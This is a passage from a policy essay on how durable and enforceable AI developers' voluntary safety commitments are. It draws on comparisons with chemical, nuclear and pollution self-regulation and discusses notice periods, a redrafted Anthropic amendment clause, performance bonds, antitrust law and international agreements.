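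Customers can usually manage with a weaker commitment. A business that builds a product on a model mostly cares whether the safeguards will last for the next year or so, and companies drop few promises that quickly. The business can also write the safeguards into its contract, or switch to another supplier if they lapse.

Employees risk more, because each has only one career. The researchers who joined OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI could reasonably have counted on the 20% of computing power that the company had promised the team. The company dissolved the team within a year. But employees can also quote a written promise in a meeting, which requires little reliance on it. That works even if they doubt that the company would keep the promise unprompted, as long as the text is still available.

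Some people have ways to hold a company to its word besides the written commitment. Brinks and colleagues describe Alison Post's research on infrastructure contracts in Argentina, where governments could change the terms regardless of the formal rules. Domestic investors with local business and political ties could renegotiate when that happened, so they often did better than foreign multinationals, even though the multinationals had more money and longer time horizons. A government or a very large customer is in roughly the same position with an AI company as those domestic investors, but members of the public have only the written commitment to rely on.

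It also matters whether people know how weak a promise is. One with a P of 0.3 does less damage if everyone knows that than if people think P is 0.9. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic in 2026 because it had let them think its pause commitment was binding, when the policy had always contained an escape clause. Those people had overestimated P.

### What a weak rule can still do

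In a footnote to their original article, Levitsky and Murillo suggest that even a rule people widely flout can be a reference point, which makes the conduct it prescribes slightly more likely than the alternatives. A safety framework can give a company's critics such a reference point. If OpenAI had not written down which protections it required, The Midas Project could not have argued that the company released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

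A rule can also go unenforced for years until someone decides to enforce it. In their essay on Latin America, Levitsky and Murillo argue that activating such a rule is often easier than changing the law, and that campaigners might do well to concentrate on it. Brinks and colleagues cite work on Mexico under Porfirio Díaz, where changes in enforcement had far-reaching effects on property rights without any change to the law's wording.

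There is a serious argument for keeping a strict promise on paper even when nobody expects the company to follow it, because a later chief executive, a court or a legislature could put it into effect. California's SB 53 did something similar when it required developers to follow frameworks they had previously been free to ignore. This argument also counts against Williams and Freund's view that dropping an unrealistic promise is better than keeping it, since a promise the company has deleted can't be put into effect later.

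But dormant rules aren't dependable. Governments that start enforcing them can stop again, as those in Bogotá, Lima and Santiago have done with street vending rules when elections gave them a reason to. A rule may also disappear just when it starts to matter. Argentina's constitution long required the president to be Catholic, which excluded hardly anyone with a chance of winning. Once non-Catholics were numerous enough to matter politically, the requirement was removed fairly quickly. A company can remove a dormant promise even more easily than a country can change its constitution.

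The most hopeful argument for weak rules rests on quasi-voluntary compliance, which Margaret Levi described in her study of taxation, *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). Compliance is only "quasi" voluntary because the state can punish those it catches evading. In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, Levi, Sacks and Tyler later extended the idea to military enlistment and tied it to whether people see their government as legitimate.

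The reliance formula shows why expectations about others matter. Suppose a developer gains 3 units by holding back a model if its rivals do the same, and loses 2 if they don't. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that they will is above 2 ÷ (3 + 2), or 40%. Raising its estimate from 35% to 45% would therefore lead it to wait instead of releasing the model. Its rivals are making the same calculation about it, so a little more confidence in one another could turn a race into restraint, and a little less could do the reverse, even if what the companies want stays the same.

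AI companies don't yet have much of what makes this work for taxes. They see little of one another's security and internal testing, so they have little reason to be confident that the others are complying. Most breaches are also fairly unlikely to be punished. And fairness is in dispute, since Anthropic gave up its pause commitment partly because it thought it shouldn't carry the burden alone. Quasi-voluntary compliance may describe well what the companies could achieve, but it isn't a reason to rely on them now.

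### What happened in other industries

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves for much longer. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful comparison because it had rules but almost no penalties. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched it in October 1989, near the end of a decade in which the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, had damaged every chemical company's reputation.

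All members of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Like an AI safety framework, the codes described what a company should do but let it set its own targets. Each company assessed its own progress each year. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had worked.

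King and Lenox had data on 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They added up the emissions of 246 chemicals that each plant had reported to the government, weighted by toxicity, and calculated how far the total was above or below what the plant's size and type of production would predict. Companies in the programme tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same line of business.

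King and Lenox found no sign that members cleaned up faster than non-members. In their simpler analysis, members improved more slowly, but this result was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so we can't conclude that the programme made members worse. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully, which would have left them with fewer easy improvements.

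The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period. Only the comparison with non-members shows why a member's falling emissions would not have proved that Responsible Care worked. King and Lenox note that the programme may have done more for non-members than for members, by drawing critics' attention to non-members. King and Lenox could compare the two groups only because the law required plants to report their emissions. AI has no equivalent register, so a similar failure in a voluntary AI programme could be hard to detect.

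In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) found that American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act were more likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because those that commit under threat mostly want the threat to go away. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

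Toffel and Short also studied a federal programme in which companies promised to find and disclose their own violations. They found that participating facilities had fewer abnormal events that release toxic pollution, and that regulators scrutinised them less. Both effects were clear among facilities with clean records, but neither appeared among those with worse records. The regulators therefore seem to have relied on a voluntary promise sensibly, by trusting it more when a company had a good record. They could do this because they had past compliance data. A regulator that wanted to treat AI developers the same way would have only a few years of patchy disclosures to use.

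The best case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American operators saw that a serious accident at one plant would hurt them all, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the arrangement as unusual because the companies oversee INPO but also gave it ample authority to press them to change.

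Much of that pressure is social. Every year INPO gathers the companies' chief executives in a closed session and shows them a ranking of the plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive whose plant comes last is in the room with his peers when they see the ranking.

The results look impressive. James Ellis, who headed INPO, said a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% by the time he spoke. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports both figures). Ellis had an obvious interest in INPO's success. The federal regulator was also at work throughout, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate its influence from INPO's. But Joseph Rees, who wrote the main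 independent study, *Hostages of Each Other*, also judged the self-regulation a success.

INPO looks weak on paper because it has no legal authority over the companies, but it has a regulator behind it, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission could then do its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. The closed session of executives is probably more frightening when they all know this can happen.

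The operators also did not offer INPO as a substitute for regulation. In 1990 two members of Congress asked federal auditors to examine INPO's relationship with the commission, including whether the commission was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) found that the industry had not set up INPO to replace the regulator. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would add to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). INPO and the nuclear commission still work together and jointly prepared the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

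AI developers might find INPO hard to copy even with a regulator behind them. In a presentation, Ellis listed what distinguished nuclear power from other industries: one accident had changed everybody's thinking, the companies served different regions and so competed less, they used almost identical technology, and they had no trade secrets to protect. AI developers sell to the same customers worldwide and guard the designs of their models. Their small number is an advantage, since there are far fewer frontier developers than the 27 members INPO had in the NRC's account. They also share a reputation to some extent, and a catastrophe at one company would probably bring regulation on all of them.

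### Whether weak promises delay the law

Voluntary promises could do harm even if companies keep them, by persuading people that a law isn't needed. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less keen on much stricter government rules when they learned that companies had adopted fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

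Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found evidence for the opposite. When companies announced a change, such as adopting sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, public support for a law on the subject could rise, though the effect depended on people's politics. The announcement may alert people to a problem they hadn't thought of as a matter for law.

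The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what some companies were already doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that would go much further. Voluntary promises may therefore make it easier to pass a law that copies them and harder to pass one that demands more. Both studies measured opinions about environmental or farming practices, so this is only a hypothesis about AI.

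It fits what happened in the American states fairly well. Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The frameworks gave legislators a working example and made it hard for companies to claim that such a duty was impossible. But California and New York also let companies keep setting their own thresholds, and tougher versions of both bills failed. Lobbying could explain that just as well. The EU went further, so existing frameworks don't rule out a stronger law.

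Delay can do harm even if the law eventually comes. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, built a mathematical model of companies, activists and a regulator. They found that the possibility of self-regulation saves on administrative costs but also leads to delays. That trade-off might be good for a slow-moving problem, but it is worse for AI, where models can change a great deal in a year.

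The federal government is the strongest example for those who think weak promises delay law. When President Trump announced the White House accord in September 2026, he said that AI companies should police themselves. His statement doesn't prove that Congress would have passed a law without the accord, since it hadn't passed one before. But if officials are holding off on a law because of the accord, they are relying on it in the way that requires the best odds that it will be kept, and they began before any auditor was due to start work.

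## What would have to change for the commitments to pass

Brinks and colleagues' three costs imply that a developer will keep a promise if doing so is less burdensome than rewriting or breaking it. Reforms can make promises harder to rewrite, which makes them more stable, or make breaches more damaging to the company, which improves enforcement. If reforms do only one of these, companies will tend to avoid their promises the other way, as they can under California's SB 53.

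### Making promises harder to rewrite

With a notice period, a company publishes a change months before it takes effect and follows the old rule in the meantime. A state leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, must give three months' notice and say which extraordinary events led to its decision. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, and American negotiators used the time to talk it into suspending its withdrawal a day before the deadline. It left in 2003 anyway, arguing that it owed only one more day's notice.

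A company that sees trouble coming can give notice early, so the period has to be longer than one might think. Suppose a model's safeguards will be six months late, and the company realises this four months before the model is ready. If the notice period is six months, the company can announce the change at once and release the model after waiting only two months. To hold the company to its promise for the whole delay, the notice period *N* would have to cover both the warning time *L* and the delay *D*:

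*N* ≥ *L* + *D* = 4 + 6 = 10 months.

Ten months is a long time in AI, and even sensible corrections would have to wait that long. The company would also carry a burden that its rivals might not share.

Another option is to require an outside body's consent to changes. Anthropic already has a candidate in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board must consult but can overrule. A short amendment could give the trust a veto. However, the trustees know less about the models than the managers do and might block an urgent correction. They might also approve every change, but people could at least see that if the trustees had to publish their votes.

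A company could also bar itself from loosening a rule once the rule is about to apply. The 27th Amendment to the US Constitution does something similar with congressional pay. A change in pay takes effect only after the next election of Representatives, so members can't vote themselves an immediate raise. This bar would have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard eight days before the standard took effect. But it has the biggest drawback of these measures, because companies often discover that a threshold makes little sense only when a model gets close to it. In July 2026 Anthropic explained that its threshold for automated research had "proven difficult to operationalize". A workable bar therefore needs an exception, and someone outside the company should control that exception.

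Companies can easily give reasons for each change, and SB 53 already makes large developers do so, but they choose which questions to answer. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025, it argued that insiders added little risk but didn't say whether it could have met the older standard on time. Requiring companies to answer a fixed list of questions would prevent such omissions, although a company could answer them all and still make the change.

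### Anthropic's amendment clause, redrafted

Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The company publishes the new version no later than the day it takes effect and records the differences in a log. Nearly the same clause applied when the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. A stronger version could read:

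1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them. A change that only adds duties takes effect on publication.
2. A change loosens the policy if it permits something the current text forbids, or ends a duty to test, report or accept review. In case of doubt, an outside reviewer decides.
3. The company publishes any loosening at least 180 days before it takes effect. It states what it has learned since the last version, which models the change affects, and whether it could have met the old rule on time.
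4. A loosening needs the consent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which publishes its vote and its reasons.
5. Once the company or the outside reviewer has written that it cannot confidently rule out that a model has reached a threshold, no loosening of the duties at that threshold applies to that model or to any more capable one. The trust can lift this bar only if the reviewer publicly agrees that the company drew the threshold badly.
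6. If following a rule would itself raise the risk of catastrophe, the board and the trust can suspend the rule for 30 days. They announce this within a day and cannot renew it without the reviewer's agreement.
7. Paragraphs 1 to 6 also govern changes to this clause.

Without paragraph 7, the board could delete the clause one day and the pause commitment the next.

The table applies the redraft to the main parts of the February rewrite. Williams and Freund describe the last part, in which Version 3.0 dropped a duty from the old policy. If a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would have had to make an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

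| Part of version 3.0 | Actual start | Start under the redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reports and safety roadmap added | 24 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 |
| Pause commitment removed | 24 February 2026 | 23 August 2026 at the earliest, with the trust's consent |
| Security against state-level theft reduced to a recommendation | 24 February 2026 | 23 August 2026 at the earliest, with the trust's consent |
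| Affirmative case at the entry-level research threshold dropped | 24 February 2026 | Probably blocked for Claude Opus 4.6 and more capable models |

For six months the public would have had both the new reports and the old promises. After that, whether the pause commitment survived would have depended on the trustees. Outsiders can't tell how they would have voted, because the board only had to consult them.

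The last row is marked "probably" because Anthropic admitted that ruling out this threshold for Opus 4.6 took more subjective judgement than it would like, and a reviewer could fairly call that a failure to rule it out confidently. On that reading, the duty to write an affirmative case would have stayed in force, though Anthropic would have had to write one only when a model reached the threshold.

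The 180-day notice period would have ended on 23 August, 79 days before Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research. Paragraph 5 might have kept the pause commitment in force, since METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed that threshold. But METR would have had to put this in writing before 23 August, so the outcome could have depended on how fast a few reviewers worked. A one-year notice period would have been safer, because it would have kept the commitment in force until 24 February 2027.

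The redraft could also have imposed a heavy burden. It would have postponed the narrower security standard of May 2025 to 10 November, so Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the older standard or wait up to 172 days. If Anthropic was right that the older standard hardly affected the risk, either option would have added very little safety.

A board that ignored its old amendment clause could ignore this one too, so where the company puts the clause matters. If the clause were in the framework the company publishes under SB 53, loosening that framework without notice might break the law, although no court has considered the question. If so, the state would be enforcing the company's own limit on rewriting its framework, which would partly repair the act's main weakness.

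### Making breaches visible and expensive

Nobody can show that a company has broken a duty to make "significant effort". Williams and Freund suggest duties that are easier to check, such as minimum staffing or investment for the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap, or board approval before the company deploys any model above a certain capability level. An auditor could count the staff and money, and check the board's minutes for the vote. They think such duties would be fairly cheap.

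Precise numbers go out of date, however, as Anthropic found with the 1% of computing power its first policy set aside for drawing out a model's abilities. Numbers are therefore better suited to budgets and deadlines than to test methods.

Even a precise duty needs a monitor who can report a breach. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding in September 2026 that, in Anthropic's own long reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic's policy rules out outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and says they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. But Anthropic selects them, with the trust's approval.

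An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid matters a great deal. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to assign some auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund, and recheck some of their readings. The economists reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one, and that the factories they audited cut their pollution. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because few people are qualified to audit a frontier model and companies worry about leaks.

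A company can also agree on the penalty in advance, for instance in a contract. The Italian energy company Enel sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed an emissions target. It missed the target for 2023, and the rate went up without a lawsuit. A large customer could similarly write an AI developer's safety framework into their contract, with a fixed payment for each breach.

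A company might instead deposit money that it loses if it breaks its word. American coal companies generally have to post a bond before they mine, which they forfeit if they don't restore the land. To deter a breach, the bond has to be larger than the cost of complying divided by the chance of losing the money. If delaying a model costs $2.5 million a week, as in the earlier example, a six-month delay costs $65 million. With a one in five chance that a breach leads to forfeiture, the bond would have to be

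$65 million ÷ 0.2 = $325 million.

If audits raised the chance to one in two, the bond needed would fall to $130 million. A company of OpenAI's size could afford either sum, but a bond that large could shut out a small company. No frontier developer is known to have posted such a bond. A company that did would have to let an outsider decide when it forfeits the money.

Governments could attach similar conditions to a licence, provided they publish them. Nolan reports that critics worry Washington's unpublished rulebook for frontier models could quietly give some developers a head start. Representative Lori Trahan told Nolan that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Trahan co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would place oversight in such an agency.

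People outside an AI company can sometimes enforce its commitments. Levitsky and Murillo describe how the constitutions of Brazil and South Africa included rights to housing and health care that the state could not yet guarantee. Activists could then press for those rights in legislatures and courts, and though enforcement was uneven, the issue stayed on the agenda. Most AI safety promises give outsiders no similar way to press for enforcement. A contract could provide one by giving a named independent organisation the right to sue.

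### Proposals for federal law

A statute could make the commitments more stable and easier to enforce, because a company can't repeal it and a government can punish violations. Several American proposals would make parts of the voluntary system compulsory. According to EY, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require outside audits, transparency reports, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI published its own plan on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the plan would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Anthropic has called for binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

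Amodei went further in November, when he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The first three would mostly extend what some companies already do. The last two would restore some of the restraint in the old pause commitments and apply it to every developer.

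The main dispute is whether a federal law should replace state laws. The Great American AI Act would override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models. Amodei opposes broad preemption, and Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei also argues that complying with federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes carelessly. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

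Preemption could make regulation less stable even if the federal law started out strict. If Congress overrode the California, New York and Illinois laws and a later Congress weakened the federal one, companies would have few American rules left to follow. But three or four state laws with different definitions and deadlines cost companies money, and a developer subject to all of them may spend its effort on paperwork.

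None of these proposals looks close to passing. Basu notes that the White House accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for something tougher. But David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, treated the accord as an accomplishment in itself.

### Wrong rules and backlash

One objection to this is that people who write rules for future models know very little about them. Anthropic's early threshold for models that could copy themselves, for example, lasted only a year. In a later policy, the company calls fixed lists of future controls "overly rigid", and Williams and Freund also warn the industry against settling on one approach too early.

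Their warning counts against freezing the content of a policy, but a notice period only delays changes. The delay can be worthwhile even if most changes are good. Suppose four out of five loosenings are justified, and a notice period causes the company to abandon the fifth. If each justified change costs *d* to delay and the unjustified one would have done harm *h*, the notice period pays when

0.2*h* > 0.8*d*, or *h* > 4*d*.

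A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe could easily have an *h* far more than four times its *d*, but a rule about the format of a report probably doesn't. A company would therefore do better to reserve long notice periods for its most important promises.

Strict enforcement can also provoke powerful people into abolishing a rule, as clean elections did in Argentina. By Levitsky and Murillo's account, the country chose its presidents by simple plurality in 1958 and 1963, then switched to a two-round system, and had returned to plurality by 1983. AI companies can react less drastically, by refusing to sign, as Meta did with the European code, or by lobbying for a weaker law.

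Companies can also promise less in the first place, which may be the most serious drawback of making promises hard to change. Anthropic might never have written a pause commitment in 2023 if it had needed an outsider's consent to remove it. A company could limit this problem by protecting only the promises it already keeps, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, and leaving its more ambitious goals easier to revise. But this would do little to address the risks of more dangerous models.

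Backlash may fade. Levitsky and Murillo argue that when rules are enforced for long enough, people invest in skills and organisations suited to them, so replacing the rules becomes more expensive. Developers that have hired auditors and built monitoring systems would have less to gain from abolishing the duty to use them. This suggests starting with moderate penalties and raising them on a published schedule, so that companies have time to make those investments before the rules become very expensive to follow.

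### Promises that depend on rivals' promises

A developer that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. It can sign a commitment without that risk if its promise takes effect only when they make the same promise. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, for example, took effect only after at least 11 parties, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had joined. An agreement among AI companies could begin when, say, five of the six signatories of the White House accord had accepted identical terms.

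Such a promise could do better on both of Levitsky and Murillo's measures, stability and enforcement. Each company would have less reason to rewrite its promise while the others kept theirs, and each would know that its own breach could release everyone else. But the promise needs verification, because otherwise a company can escape it by saying that it doesn't trust its rivals to keep theirs.

The verification needn't be perfect. In the earlier example, a developer held back if it thought the chance that its rivals would do the same was above 40%. Suppose it starts at 35%, and a monitor who would catch a breach half the time finds nothing. If the monitor never raises a false alarm, the developer should now put the chance that its rivals are complying at

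0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5) ≈ 52%.

So even a monitor who misses half of all breaches could persuade the developer to hold back, as long as the rivals can't work out which breaches the monitor tends to miss.

Some of Anthropic's duties already depend on what its rivals do, but Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions are met. A better arrangement would keep the stricter duty in force unless an independent monitor found that a rival had broken its own commitment. Amodei (2026) puts verification first for this reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposes that companies begin by admitting embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, though he notes that this step would raise legal difficulties. Finally, governments would seek a global arrangement.

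### Antitrust law

The legal difficulties began six days after the essay, on 18 September 2026, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

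The evidence she describes is all public. On the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded that they agreed. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That statement asked the government to support a global effort, which is quite different from making a private deal.

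The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. No court had ruled on the merits by early December. Public statements of support may also fall well short of an agreement.

The theory has some legal basis, though. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against members bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap, unsafe work. The court rejected this defence because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. An agreement to release models more slowly could run into the same problem, however good the companies' reasons were.

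Companies run less legal risk if they share information about dangerous behaviour or agree on how to test for it, and then each decide separately when to release a model. An explicit agreement to limit the speed of development is much riskier. Promises of the form "we will if you will" fall in between, because a court might read two of them published side by side as an offer and an acceptance.

Amodei had anticipated the problem. According to Huamani, he wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs "or at least" enabled them, and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate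 under an exemption. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a conspiracy.

Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed a formal exemption, but they wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies predict what the Justice Department will do, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. Only a court ruling or an act of Congress could reliably protect the companies from such plaintiffs.

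One existing law, the Defense Production Act, might help. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether an agreement to slow AI would qualify, and this president seems unlikely to sponsor one.

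### Agreements between governments

Governments can agree on limits and write them into their own laws, so companies don't need to make a deal with their rivals. In its policy, Anthropic asks countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, so that developers don't benefit from the weakest rules.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made the most prominent current proposal on 30 November 2026. He wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The companies' promises most need disclosure and independent checks, but principles alone would commit governments to little. The compact would need a notice period for leaving it and inspectors who could publish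 their findings to do well on Levitsky and Murillo's test. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so British developers would not face new duties at home for now.

China would have to take part in any global limit, and Amodei concedes that compliance would be hard to verify. The White House has taken the smaller step of moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this but argued that the United States should keep its controls on chip exports. A hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, and neither can easily tell when the other has failed to report an incident. But it is easy to set up, and each report that proved accurate would give the other side a little more reason to believe the next one.
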